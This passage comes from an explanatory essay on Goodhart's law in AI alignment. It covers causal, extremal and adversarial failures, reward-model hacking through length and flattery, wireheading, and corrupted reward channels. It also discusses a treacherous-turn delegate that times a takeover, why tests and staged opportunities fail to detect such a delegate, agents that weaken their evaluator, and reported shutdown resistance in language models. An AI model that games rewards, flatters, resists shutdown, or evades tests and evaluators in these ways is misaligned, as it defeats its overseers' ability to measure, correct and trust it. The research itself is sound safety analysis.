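The delegate starts by moving straight in the direction of M, and G also increases as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. When the delegate reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along it. If it then moves at an angle φ to the direction of M, its angle to the direction of G could be as large as φ + θ, and G may fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The principal can tell when the sum passes 90 degrees because the gain in M per unit of distance, which the principal can measure, falls below sin θ times its initial rate. With θ = 30 degrees, the principal should stop when the rate has fallen by half.

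In the earlier example of happiness x and beauty y, with M = x and G = x + y, the directions of M and G differ by 45 degrees, so the principal should stop the delegate when the rate falls below 0.71. Starting from (3, 3), the rate is 1 until the spare resources run out at (3.58, 3). Each further unit of happiness then reduces beauty by 1.5 units, and the rate drops to 0.55. The rule therefore stops the delegate at (3.58, 3), exactly where G starts to fall.

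It can do so because distance includes changes in beauty. A principal who could observe only happiness would see a rate of 1 throughout. The rule therefore requires the principal to notice everything that changes, though not to say how much each change matters. The principal must also have the right angle, since one who wrongly assumed θ = 10 degrees would let the delegate continue until G was about 5.7, below its starting value of 6.

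Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids, random networks of states and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of M and G. Without early stopping, G rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the rule and the correct angle, it never did. But the rule stops as soon as any G within the angle could fall, even if the actual G would continue to rise. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping.

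Neth's "chill optimization" stops whenever things get worse and requires no estimate of θ. After each stop, the principal looks for a better proxy and starts again. This does not guarantee an improvement, since G could fall immediately, and the principal acts only after some harm has occurred. Neth finds the approach plausible for public policy, although legal or institutional reasons can keep a failing policy in place. For an AI system, the approach assumes the system lets people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but thinks it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

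Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The outcome depends on the tails of X and G, and people who cannot state G mathematically cannot determine the tail of X. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that, for general-purpose AI systems, strong optimization will eventually reduce G, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that M leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, and suggest either stopping training early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

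The argument gives a reason to stop somewhere but no way to decide where. A safety margin has to be measured from the breaking point, so if nobody can locate that point, nobody can tell whether the margin is wide enough. An unstated goal also does not by itself make the error unknowable. People who can't write down G can often still judge individual outcomes, and these judgements provide some evidence about c, ρ or θ, though little about rare cases.

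Their proposal restricts training, which makes the system less capable at everything it does. A quantilizer limits only what the system chooses, so it can keep all of its ability to predict, but the principal then has to trust that the limit stays in place.

### Failures that a limit leaves in place

All these methods assume that modest optimization is good for the principal. If raising M does not raise G, a limit reduces the damage, but even a little optimization is wasted. For example, low heels add less to a basketball player's measured height than high heels do, but they do not make anybody play better.

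The mistake can also make c misleading. If the principal calculates c from naturally tall players, the average error may be small, but it is a poor guide to the error when a coach changes the players' shoes. The trusted distribution has to describe actions that somebody carries out, and the principal has to measure G after those actions. If a third of the coaches in P hand out heels, and their players measure tallest, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 will hand out heels every time.

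An adversary inside the trusted distribution presents a similar problem. Suppose 2% of the plans in P come from someone with other aims, who designed them to score higher on M than any honest plan. The numbers are then the same as for answer C. Imitating P selects one of these plans 2% of the time, while a quantilizer selects one 20% of the time with f = 0.1 and every time with f = 0.02. No choice of f brings the share below 2%. If the adversary can add more plans to the source the principal draws P from, that share rises, and c rises with it, while the principal still relies on the old estimate.

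## Causal Goodhart: changing the proxy without changing the goal

MIRI gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain go together, so selecting days with many umbrellas will select wet days. But carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. As with the basketball players' heels, doing it in moderation would not help either.

### Finding a high score and forcing one

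Suppose that a shared cause Z influences both the proxy M and the goal G. Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and M and G each equal Z plus their own independent noise of the same size. A principal who finds a case with M = 3 can expect a G of 1.5, because a high M is evidence of a high Z. If a delegate forces M to 3 instead, the score carries no information about Z, and the expected G is 0. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means that someone sets a variable from outside,

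E[G | M = 3] = 1.5, but E[G | do(M = 3)] = 0.

An intervention can raise G as well as M, depending on which variable the delegate sets. Setting Z to 3 gives M and G an expected value of 3 each, so the expected G is twice what the principal could expect from finding a case with the same score.

Forcing M up also makes it less useful for selection. Out of 1,000 ordinary cases, about 17 have an M of at least 3, and their average G is about 1.75. If a delegate forces M up to that level in another 100 cases chosen at random, the average G among high-scoring cases drops to about 0.23.

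### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions by where they fall in a diagram of causes.

**Shared cause.** Arrows run from Z to both M and G, and the delegate sets Z. In their example, students take two tests whose scores are correlated, and a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Both scores may rise, but the students now differ less in those skills, which were one reason the scores were correlated. In the model above, if training cuts the variance of Z to a quarter, the correlation between M and G falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If it brings everyone to the same Z, the correlation falls to 0, and choosing among the students by M no longer helps, though they may be better off than before.

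**Intermediary.** The goal G affects an intermediate variable, which in turn affects the proxy M, and the delegate sets the intermediate variable. For example, what students have learned influences what they write in an exam, which determines their grade. A teacher who dictates the answers raises the grade without changing what the students have learned.

In **metric manipulation**, the delegate sets the metric M directly, as when a teacher alters the grades in the record. The earlier relationship between M and the goal G makes no difference.

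These failures can occur without any mistake about how M and G were related. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills. Building many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to make the model inaccurate.

A principal can have the wrong causal diagram without suffering a causal failure. Suppose the principal only selects among existing cases and thinks that M causes G, when in fact Z causes both. M still helps predict G as long as Z varies among those cases. If they all have Z = 0, however, a case with M = 3 has an expected G of 0, just as if somebody had forced M to 3. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal Goodhart, because the conditions under which M was informative have changed.

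### Cheaper ways to raise the score

A more capable delegate usually knows more ways to raise M. Suppose two delegates each have a budget of 10, and raising the shared cause Z costs 5 per unit. The first delegate knows only this method, so it raises Z by 2, and M and G both rise by 2. The second also knows how to set M directly, which costs 2 per unit. It raises M by 5 and leaves G unchanged, so it follows its instructions better than the first but achieves nothing for the principal.

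A small drop in the cost of setting M directly can eliminate the gain in G. If setting M directly costs 5.01 per unit, the delegate works on the shared cause instead, which raises both M and G by 2. At 4.99, the delegate sets M directly, which raises M by 2.004 and leaves G unchanged. A principal who watches only M would see almost no difference.

Extra capability can also help. If the delegate learned to raise the shared cause at 1 per unit, it would choose that method over direct manipulation at 2 per unit, and both M and G would rise by 10. The outcome depends on which method takes fewer resources per unit. The principal can influence this, for instance by guarding the records so that altering them takes more resources than honest work. Tampering can remain possible, but the guard has to cover every easy way to manipulate M, including those only the delegate has thought of.

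### Whose causal model improves

MIRI writes that the only way to avoid causal Goodhart is to "get counterfactuals right", which means correctly predicting what would happen under each possible action. MIRI adds that even a correct theory of counterfactuals guarantees little without realizability.

Yet the delegate that raised M by 5 correctly predicted the effect of each action on M, and it may have known that G would not move. A better causal model would only have helped it find an even easier way to raise M. As with Bayesian correction, the delegate's knowledge protects the principal only if the delegate is trying to raise G. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) similarly argue that intelligence is no threat in a system that only strives to help people achieve their own goals. They measure misalignment by the expected difference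 between the agent's utility and the human's under the policy the agent actually starts with, so it doesn't matter how well M and G agreed before the delegate began to act.

A capable delegate will probably have a good causal model even if nobody builds one in. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives utility that depends on the environment. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

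Their first theorem concerns an agent with zero regret under every such change and every random mixture of changes. For almost all environments, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions alone which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. The observer varies the mixture to find where the agent switches from one decision to another, then calculates the probabilities from these switching points. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer obtains an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

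They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused some side effects, and the doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out which. To make good decisions there and in many other wards, the doctor must know roughly how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a causal model of its environment can find good policies for any objective defined on the model's variables without further data. They suggest this may explain how training on narrow objectives can produce general competence. For the principal, the converse means that a model good enough to raise G can be used equally well to raise M.

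The first theorem may establish even less than this, because it covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility. If the delegate's utility is M, and a shared cause influences both M and G, G is not one of those variables. The delegate could adapt perfectly to every change while knowing nothing about how its actions affect G. Where G influences M, as learning influences grades, the delegate's model would have to include G, but the delegate would still have no reason to prefer raising M by improving G.

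The proofs also leave out tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, which are the tasks where causal Goodhart arises. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result and suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning how its actions change the state of the world.

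A more promising use of these theorems is to improve the principal's model instead of the delegate's. Richens and Everitt propose extracting an interpretable causal model from a capable agent, and they tested this on simulated environments with two hidden variables. But the observer has to know the agent's utility function and see its decisions under a wide range of interventions. If the agent's utility is M, the extracted model may also leave out what causes G, which is what the principal most needs to know.

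### Rewarding real improvement

A principal could choose M so that the easiest way to raise it also raises G. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) ask what someone has to know to do this. They imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Each applicant makes the change that raises their score the most, net of the effort it takes.

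The company's rule leads applicants to improve if contributing to such projects makes people better programmers. If better programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise the score without raising skill, which Miller and colleagues call gaming. Applicants have aims of their own, but the same reasoning applies to a delegate whose only goal is a high M.

Miller and colleagues show that rewarding only the causes of G is too simple a rule for a principal. In their example, practice raises skill (G), and skill raises a measured feature (M). The company rewards only the measured feature, which has no effect on skill. An applicant can change practice by a and the measured feature by m, and the cost depends on how the two changes interact. The costs in the table are special cases of their general formula.

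| Cost of the changes | Change in practice | Change in M | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| a²/2 − am + m² (cheaper to raise both together) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a²/2 + m²/2 (no interaction) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| a²/2 + am + m² (cheaper to raise M while practising less) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In every row, the company uses the same rule, M rises by the same amount, and the applicant's cost is one half. Yet the rule makes applicants better, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse, depending on which changes can be made together at low cost. A delegate that discovers a new technique changes these costs, so a proxy that used to encourage real improvement can stop doing so even if the principal changes nothing.

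Miller and colleagues also prove that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone has a procedure that always finds a rule leading to improvement, or correctly reports that none exists, and knows which variables are directly linked but not the direction of influence. For each linked pair, they can treat one variable as the goal and make the other the only thing applicants can change. The changeable variable is the cause if the procedure finds a rule, and the effect if it doesn't. Using the procedure once per link therefore reveals the direction of every link, which generally cannot be determined from observational data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve the average value of its effect.

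Miller and colleagues stress that it is still possible to design good incentives. Causal inference is often feasible, particularly for someone who can run experiments. The theorem means that a principal cannot avoid causal inference by choosing a clever rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning algorithm that accounts both for people changing their features in response to a rule and for the effect of those changes on the true outcome. Much of the earlier research in the field had assumed that the true outcome stayed fixed.

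### Caution based on a mistaken model

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) argues that being careful is less likely to prevent causal errors than regressional or extremal ones. Someone worried about extreme values can move slowly and check the results before going further. With a causal error, the action may change how the system works, and the harm may become obvious only after a long delay. His example is killing birds that eat crops but also eat other pests.

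Garrabrant suggested using statistics to check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. Manheim replies that even randomized trials do not reveal the full causal structure unless they test every combination of factors. Twenty factors that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations. He expects mistakes about causal structure to appear when more capable AI systems are fully deployed, rather than in limited tests, because test environments are usually too well specified to contain surprises. He thinks systems already in use avoid the problem because people typically choose the systems' available actions with the important causes in mind.

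Manheim also doubts that limits on a delegate's impact would help. Suppose the delegate's model predicts that killing the birds will save 10 tonnes of grain and have no other effect. A penalty on predicted side effects is then zero, however heavily the principal weights it. If the surviving insects then eat 30 tonnes, the delegate has done great damage without exceeding the limit. A human who approves the plan based on its predicted results will miss the damage too. Manheim exempts only AI systems that answer questions and take no actions.

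Readers disputed how much of this is new and how far it applies. One replied that a well-designed agent would know about the risk of causal error and act conservatively where that risk was high. Manheim doubted that existing research programmes dealt with the difficulty of identifying causes while interfering as little as possible, but he allowed that an agent might recognize where it doesn't understand the causes and take extra care there. The same reader questioned his claim that discovering causes is computationally intractable. Manheim cited a paper and acknowledged that computational complexity was not his field.

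Another reader proposed three remedies:

- An impact measure could include predicted changes to the causal structure itself. Comparing predictions with and without the action might reveal a change even if both predictions were wrong.
- People could give the delegate their own causal model along with M, so that it could check whether a plan broke their assumptions.
- The delegate could explain how its plan would raise M. If M is a happiness score from an online questionnaire and the plan is to hack the questionnaire, people can reject it without understanding the hacking.

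Manheim answered that the last two require people to understand the domain, which they often don't. He was also unsure how the impact measure could account for the many possible causal structures.

His argument is strongest when the delegate is itself mistaken. In the bird example, a delegate that knew more about insects would have predicted the loss, and an impact limit would then have worked. The delegate that sets M directly is the opposite case, because its predictions are correct and more knowledge makes the problem worse. An explanation of the plan is most useful there, since the delegate knows it will alter the record and could say so. The principal still has to be able to trust the explanation.

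### Judging a plan by the present goal

MIRI illustrates wireheading with an agent that learns from a reward button, which people press when they like what the agent does. A sufficiently capable agent has a reason to seize the button. The same is true if the button is built into the agent as a box that issues rewards. Even if the box punishes attempts to tamper with it, an agent that understands the situation can gain by disabling the punishment too.

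Dewey's observation-utility agent avoids this by predicting the world each plan would produce and scoring that prediction with the reward box as it is now. Suppose that honest work would earn 10 from the box, while rewiring the box would make it output 1,000 with the work left undone. An agent that maximizes the box's future output would rewire it. The current box gives the completed work 10 and the undone work 0, so the observation-utility agent has no incentive to rewire it.

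This removes the incentive to change the evaluator, but the evaluator still has to be right. If the present box overvalues a clean-looking room, the agent will hide the dirt under the carpet. MIRI points out that an agent that instead learns what humans want must first identify the humans, and a method that is only fairly good at recognizing them could bring wireheading back. The agent might find something that its method wrongly classifies as a satisfied human.

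An agent that correctly bases value on what people want may also try to change what they want. MIRI imagines a drug that makes its users care about nothing except taking it. If the agent judges success by what people want afterwards, giving everyone the drug would score very well. It could instead go by what people want today, but then it would also ignore changes of mind they have good reasons for. Skill at prediction cannot settle which rule to use, or whether there is a better one, because that is a question about G.

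### Getting feedback from somewhere else

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, change where the feedback comes from. Each state in their model has a true reward between 0 and 1, corresponding to G, and an observed reward, corresponding to M. A state is corrupt if the two rewards differ. For example, a household robot may discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

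Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well in every case. For any world, there is a mirror world with the same observations in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r. Whatever an agent gains in one world, it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the highest possible.

A Bayesian correction, which treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one, is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues prove this even for environments where only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can reach any state and stay there. After exploring, the agent settles in the state whose observed reward best indicates a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt. With 100 potentially corrupt states, the agent's long-run regret can be as high as 0.99 per step.

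They also ran a standard learning algorithm in a small grid with one goal tile worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that displayed 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, the algorithm had averaged 0.92 in observed reward and less than 0.01 in true reward. Quantilizing agents earned more true reward in the same grid.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the value of a state only while it is in that state, so if the shower breaks the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, so the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it ought to stand in the shower.

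Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives false reports. With ordinary feedback, the first state reports its own value as 0 and the second reports its own as 1. The true values could then be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, each state reports on both, and both report (0, 1). If the true values were anything else, both states would be giving false reports, so (0, 1) must be right.

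More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get reports of each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q other states. With more than 2q reports, the majority is always correct. The average regret of an agent that uses the reports as evidence of the true reward then falls to zero over time.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values could meet this condition, because people can tell a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations could also meet it if the agent receives them in a safe place such as a laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable, because actions mostly give information about states close to the current one. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state and wrongly concludes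 that the person wants to be there.

The guarantee requires that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a broken sensor. But if people wrongly believe that a harmful plan is good, they will approve it wherever the agent receives their reports, so a majority vote will approve it too. Everitt and colleagues say that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions.

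A stronger delegate also makes it harder to keep q, the number of states that can be corrupt, within its limit. Three independent sources are enough if one state can be corrupt, but the principal needs 21 if ten can be. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption stays the same over time and leave open what happens when the agent's actions can influence it. A delegate that maximizes the reports instead of the true reward they are evidence for would have a reason to influence the corruption. In the proof, the agent also visits every state, which is acceptable only if none of them causes irreversible harm.

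MIRI also points out that the original, weaker agent has to be part of the feedback loop in some way, but may not know enough to evaluate what the delegate is doing. Honest feedback doesn't help if the agent giving it doesn't understand the plan.

### Causal reward models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train a reward model on human preferences. If longer answers tend to be better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. The language model can then raise its reward by writing more, without giving a better answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that models tend to use every informative feature in their training data, including unreliable ones, even when the task is very simple.

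A small model shows why better prediction doesn't prevent this. Let G be an answer's quality and L its length, each with standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The reward model sees the length exactly but sees quality only with independent noise of standard deviation 1. All the variables are normally distributed with mean 0. The best prediction of quality is then

M = 0.39 × (noisy quality) + 0.37 × L.

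A language model that pads its answers by three standard deviations raises M by 1.1 without changing G. If the reward model ignores length, its best prediction is half the noisy quality, so padding does not increase the reward.

However, ignoring length also discards real information, and the correlation between M and G among ordinary answers drops from 0.78 to 0.71. A principal who picks the best of ten existing answers would get an expected G of about 1.20 with the length-sensitive reward model and 1.09 with the one that ignores length. The length-sensitive model is therefore better for choosing among answers that nobody has tailored to it, but worse for training a language model that can change its answers. A principal who compared the two reward models only on ordinary answers would choose the wrong one for training.

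Several recent methods try to make reward models depend only on features that cause quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds a causal penalty to reward model training to reduce biases involving length, flattery, particular concepts and demographic groups. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, which uses a language model to write altered versions of answers. Some versions improve or worsen one aspect of real quality, while others change only something irrelevant, such as formatting. Training on both kinds is meant to teach the reward model which changes matter. In the small model above, training on enough pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length would push the weight on L to zero.

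*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into causal factors and factors that should not affect the reward. The paper reports that this made the reward model less sensitive to length and flattery, which is evidence of progress on two known shortcuts. A stronger language model may still find others that nobody has tested for.

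These methods also need a source of causal knowledge. In Crome, the language model that writes the altered answers has to identify which changes affect quality, and the reward model will learn its mistakes. For instance, if the language model treats a confident tone as part of quality, training will teach the reward model to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

The papers also define causal features by different effects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* looks for the causes of an answer's true quality, while *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* looks for the causes of human preference and treats flattery as irrelevant to preference. But flattery may cause people to prefer an answer. If it does, a reward model that correctly identified every cause of their preferences would reward flattery, and a language model trained with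 that reward model would learn to flatter.

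## Adversarial Goodhart: agents who use the proxy for their own ends

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent knows which proxy the principal will use and has an aim beyond scoring well on it. A language model that learns to flatter need not be such an agent, because it may have no aim beyond a high reward. Garrabrant points out that the agent's aim and the principal's goal normally compete for the same resources. The agent therefore gains if the options with the highest M are good for it and not for the principal.

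Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures by whether the principal offers the agent an incentive. In adversarial misalignment, the principal offers none and may not know what the agent wants. The agent applies its own selection, knowing that the principal will select by the proxy M. In a cobra effect, the principal rewards the agent for a high M, and the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats the principal's purpose.

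In both cases, the agent uses the other kinds of failure. It can increase the proxy's error on ordinary options, steer towards extreme ones or interfere with causes. For example, a basketball coach could provoke a causal failure in rival teams by persuading them that wearing high heels wins games.

### Campbell's law in eight states

The psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant use his name for a form of adversarial misalignment in which the agent builds its own measure around the principal's. The principal selects on M = G + X, and the agent, whose goal is W, selects beforehand on W × X.

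In the paper, X is normally distributed, but the mechanism is easier to follow if G, X and W are each +1 or −1 and all eight combinations are equally likely. The agent keeps only the four states in which W × X = +1.

| G | X | W | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The agent has gained nothing so far, because W is still +1 in only half of the states. Then the principal selects for a high M, which also selects for a high X. The only state with M = 2 has W = +1, so choosing it always meets the agent's goal. If the agent had done nothing, the principal's choice would have met that goal half the time. Even a principal who rejects only the lowest score leaves three states, and W is +1 in two of them.

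The agent does better the harder the principal selects for a high proxy score. Suppose the principal's goal G, the agent's goal W and an error term X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy M is G + X. If the agent keeps only the states where W × X is positive, W averages 0 across those states, but it averages 0.42 among those with M = 1 and 0.77 among those with M = 3. W × X is uncorrelated with W before the principal selects, so the agent's rule doesn't look self-serving.

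In the eight-state example, the principal loses nothing, because G is also +1 in the chosen state. The agent does harm when its goal conflicts with the principal's. Suppose W = −G, and X is either +1.1 or −1.1. Without the agent, the principal would choose a state with M = 2.1, where G = +1. The agent's selection leaves only states with G = +1 and X = −1.1, which score −0.1, and states with G = −1 and X = +1.1, which score 0.1. The principal chooses a state with the higher score, so G is always −1.

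With errors of +0.9 and −0.9, the two scores would be 0.1 and −0.1, and the principal would still choose correctly. The agent can reverse the choice only if the error can outweigh the goal. A more accurate proxy therefore gives some protection, but a more capable agent may find or create larger errors.

### Cobra effects

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the cobra population ended up larger than before. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the reward as a change in the agent's goal from W to W + M.

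In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy M through a cause that the principal had overlooked, often because it had never varied. The number of dead cobras used to depend on hunting because nobody had bred cobras for money. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises M only by selecting cases. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival could turn away the sickest ones.

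The same act can belong to different categories depending on whether the person who performs it also set the goal. A teacher who sets the goal and then alters the grades is manipulating their own metric, which is a causal failure. If a school pays the teacher according to the grades, altering them is a cobra effect.

A delegate that cares only about M is the limiting case where W is 0. Its failures are causal, extremal or regressional, and they end when the principal stops rewarding M. An agent with its own W keeps pursuing it after the reward ends, and may accept the reward for now because doing so helps it pursue W later.

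### Outsiders, the delegate and the search

An adversary can be an outsider, the delegate itself, or a strategy that turns up in the delegate's search. Outsiders don't need unusual abilities to game a proxy. In 2003, *The New York Times* quoted a basketball player who had been listed at seven feet ever since he told his college team's information officer that he wanted to be that tall. Garrabrant considers this kind of manipulation the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

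A capable delegate could protect the principal from outsiders, since it may be better at detecting lies, but only if it has a reason to look for them. A delegate told to recruit players with a high listed height has no such reason, because a false listing satisfies the instruction as well as a true one.

A delegate that is itself the adversary is harder to deal with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In Garrabrant's account, G is doing what humans want forever. M is behaving well during training, while the AI is too weak to seize control. W is whatever the AI wants to do with the universe. Good behaviour is the best way for a weak AI to pursue W, so M and G agree perfectly while it is weak.

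Suppose a delegate values continued cooperation at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 10%. At 5%, it behaves as a trustworthy delegate would. If the chance rises to 15%, it will make an attempt, even though its goal hasn't changed.

A search for high M can also select a harmful strategy that nobody intended. In Garrabrant's example, somebody runs a complicated search for a plan to reach Mars. One plan is to build a superintelligent AI that will get them there but also kill them.

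### The malign universal prior

Garrabrant also applies the idea to the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction. Each program that could have produced the data so far gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The prediction is the weighted average of these programs' predictions.

The user wants programs that will predict well forever (the goal, G), but the method can only favour programs that have predicted well so far (the proxy, M). Some programs might simulate a world containing intelligent agents who realize that somebody is relying on the program's output. These agents could predict accurately for a while, then make a false prediction to influence the user's world (their own goal, W).

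If the honest program is 100 bits long and the treacherous one is 110, the honest one has 1,024 times as much weight. The ratio would be reversed if the treacherous program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one. In either case, more data doesn't change the ratio as long as both predict correctly. The first wrong prediction would eliminate the treacherous program, so the agents inside it would have a reason to save that prediction for an occasion that mattered.

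No computer can run the universal prior, and the danger depends on whether treacherous programs are short enough to get much weight. The example still shows how adversaries can appear in a method that consists only of a rule for weighing hypotheses.

The same worry applies to a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to make the original agent more capable instead of building a successor. Many simulated copies of the agent would each work on part of a problem. MIRI points out that the agent must know how to divide the problem without creating harmful computations. With so much computing power, it might run a brute-force search, which would be subject to Goodhart's law.

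### Why weak tests do not reveal an adversary

MIRI gives two reasons why adversarial Goodhart is even harder to see at low levels of optimization than the other variants. Adversaries will not want to start manipulating until the tests are over, and adversaries that come from the system's own search will not appear until that search is powerful enough. In MIRI's rough order of appearance, adversarial failures come last, after regressional, causal and extremal ones. That order doesn't fit adversaries outside the system, who can lie about their height, for example, without any powerful optimizer.

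The treacherous delegate described above will pass every test as long as its chance of a successful betrayal is 5%. A principal who is initially 1% confident that the delegate is treacherous should still be 1% confident after it passes a thousand tests, because a trustworthy delegate would have passed them too.

Real adversaries may make mistakes. If a delegate gives itself away in one test out of 1,000, then 1,000 tests will catch it 63% of the time and 5,000 tests will catch it 99%. If a more capable delegate gives itself away in only one test out of a million, 1,000 tests will catch it 0.1% of the time. The principal could also stage false opportunities to take over, but a more capable delegate will be better at recognizing them.

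Adversaries can arise in a search. Suppose one plan in ten million is adversarial and scores above every non-adversarial plan. A search of 1,000 plans finds such a plan once in 10,000 runs, so a principal who tests the search 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing one. A search of 100 million plans will almost always choose one. As with a rare flaw, an audit of ordinary options would miss the adversarial plan, but inspecting the winner afterwards is less reliable here. A flawed option scores high on M by accident and may look odd, whereas an adversarial plan may include measures to pass the inspection.

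### What a fixed evaluator leaves out

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) ask what happens if an evaluator cannot measure everything the principal cares about. They adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in which workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones.

In their model, a task has N qualities, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It cares partly about its score and partly about the principal's goal. They prove that the agent puts less effort than the principal would like into every unmeasured quality, and that this lowers G. The result requires both the best plan and the agent's plan to give some effort to every quality. If the best plan puts everything into one measured quality,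 the agent may choose the same plan, in which case G is no lower.

For example, suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, and spending e units on a quality produces √e of it. G is highest, at 14.1, when the agent spends 50 units on each. The evaluator measures only one of the qualities.

| Weight on the score | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the other quality | G |
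|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| one half | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| nine tenths | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

With four times as much effort, the agent in the last row would double G to 21.9, but the shortfall from the best plan would also double, from 3.2 to 6.4. In this model, extra capability still benefits the principal as long as the evaluator stays fixed, though more of the possible benefit is lost. A score that leaves something out is enough to cause this loss, even if the agent has no hidden aim.

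Wang and Huang propose measuring this distortion before deployment. Their index divides the agent's weight on a quality by the principal's. Developers could estimate it from how strongly a reward model responds to each quality. For example, if the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, developers can expect the agent to flatter users.

An index below 1 doesn't always mean too little effort, although they claim it does, because an index is informative only in comparison with the others. If the score in the middle row valued the measured quality at 0.8 instead of 1, the index for that quality would be 0.9. The agent would still spend 76 units on it, well above the ideal 50, because the index for the other quality is only 0.5.

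Another proof concerns agents that use tools. The number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because the agent can also combine tools well or badly. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality, ten tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A principal who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. In general, coverage falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget also grows with the square of the number of tools.

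Wang and Huang conclude that the harm grows without limit too, but this doesn't follow from their proof. They prove that there is some loss, but not that it rises as the measured share falls, and many of the new qualities could be unimportant. They also reject judging the whole outcome with a single score, because one number carries so little information. But G is a single number in their own model, so one score could in principle be enough, though the right one is difficult to find.

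### When the agent can weaken the evaluator

The proofs assume that the agent cannot affect the evaluator. Wang and Huang call this case the Goodhart regime and contrast it with a Campbell regime, in which the agent spends some of its resources on making its work harder to evaluate. The agent can do this without tampering with the evaluator's code, by producing outputs too complex for the evaluator to judge accurately.

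They conjecture that an agent does best by putting everything into its work until its capability reaches some threshold, above which returns on further work have diminished so much that it gains more by weakening the evaluator. They also conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off.

A simple case with invented numbers illustrates both conjectures. An agent has B units of effort. Spending e units on work earns it 10√e points and gives the principal the same amount of value. Each unit spent on weakening the evaluator earns the agent one point and reduces the principal's value by half a point.

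| Agent's capability (B) | Effort on work | Effort on weakening the evaluator | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 45 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

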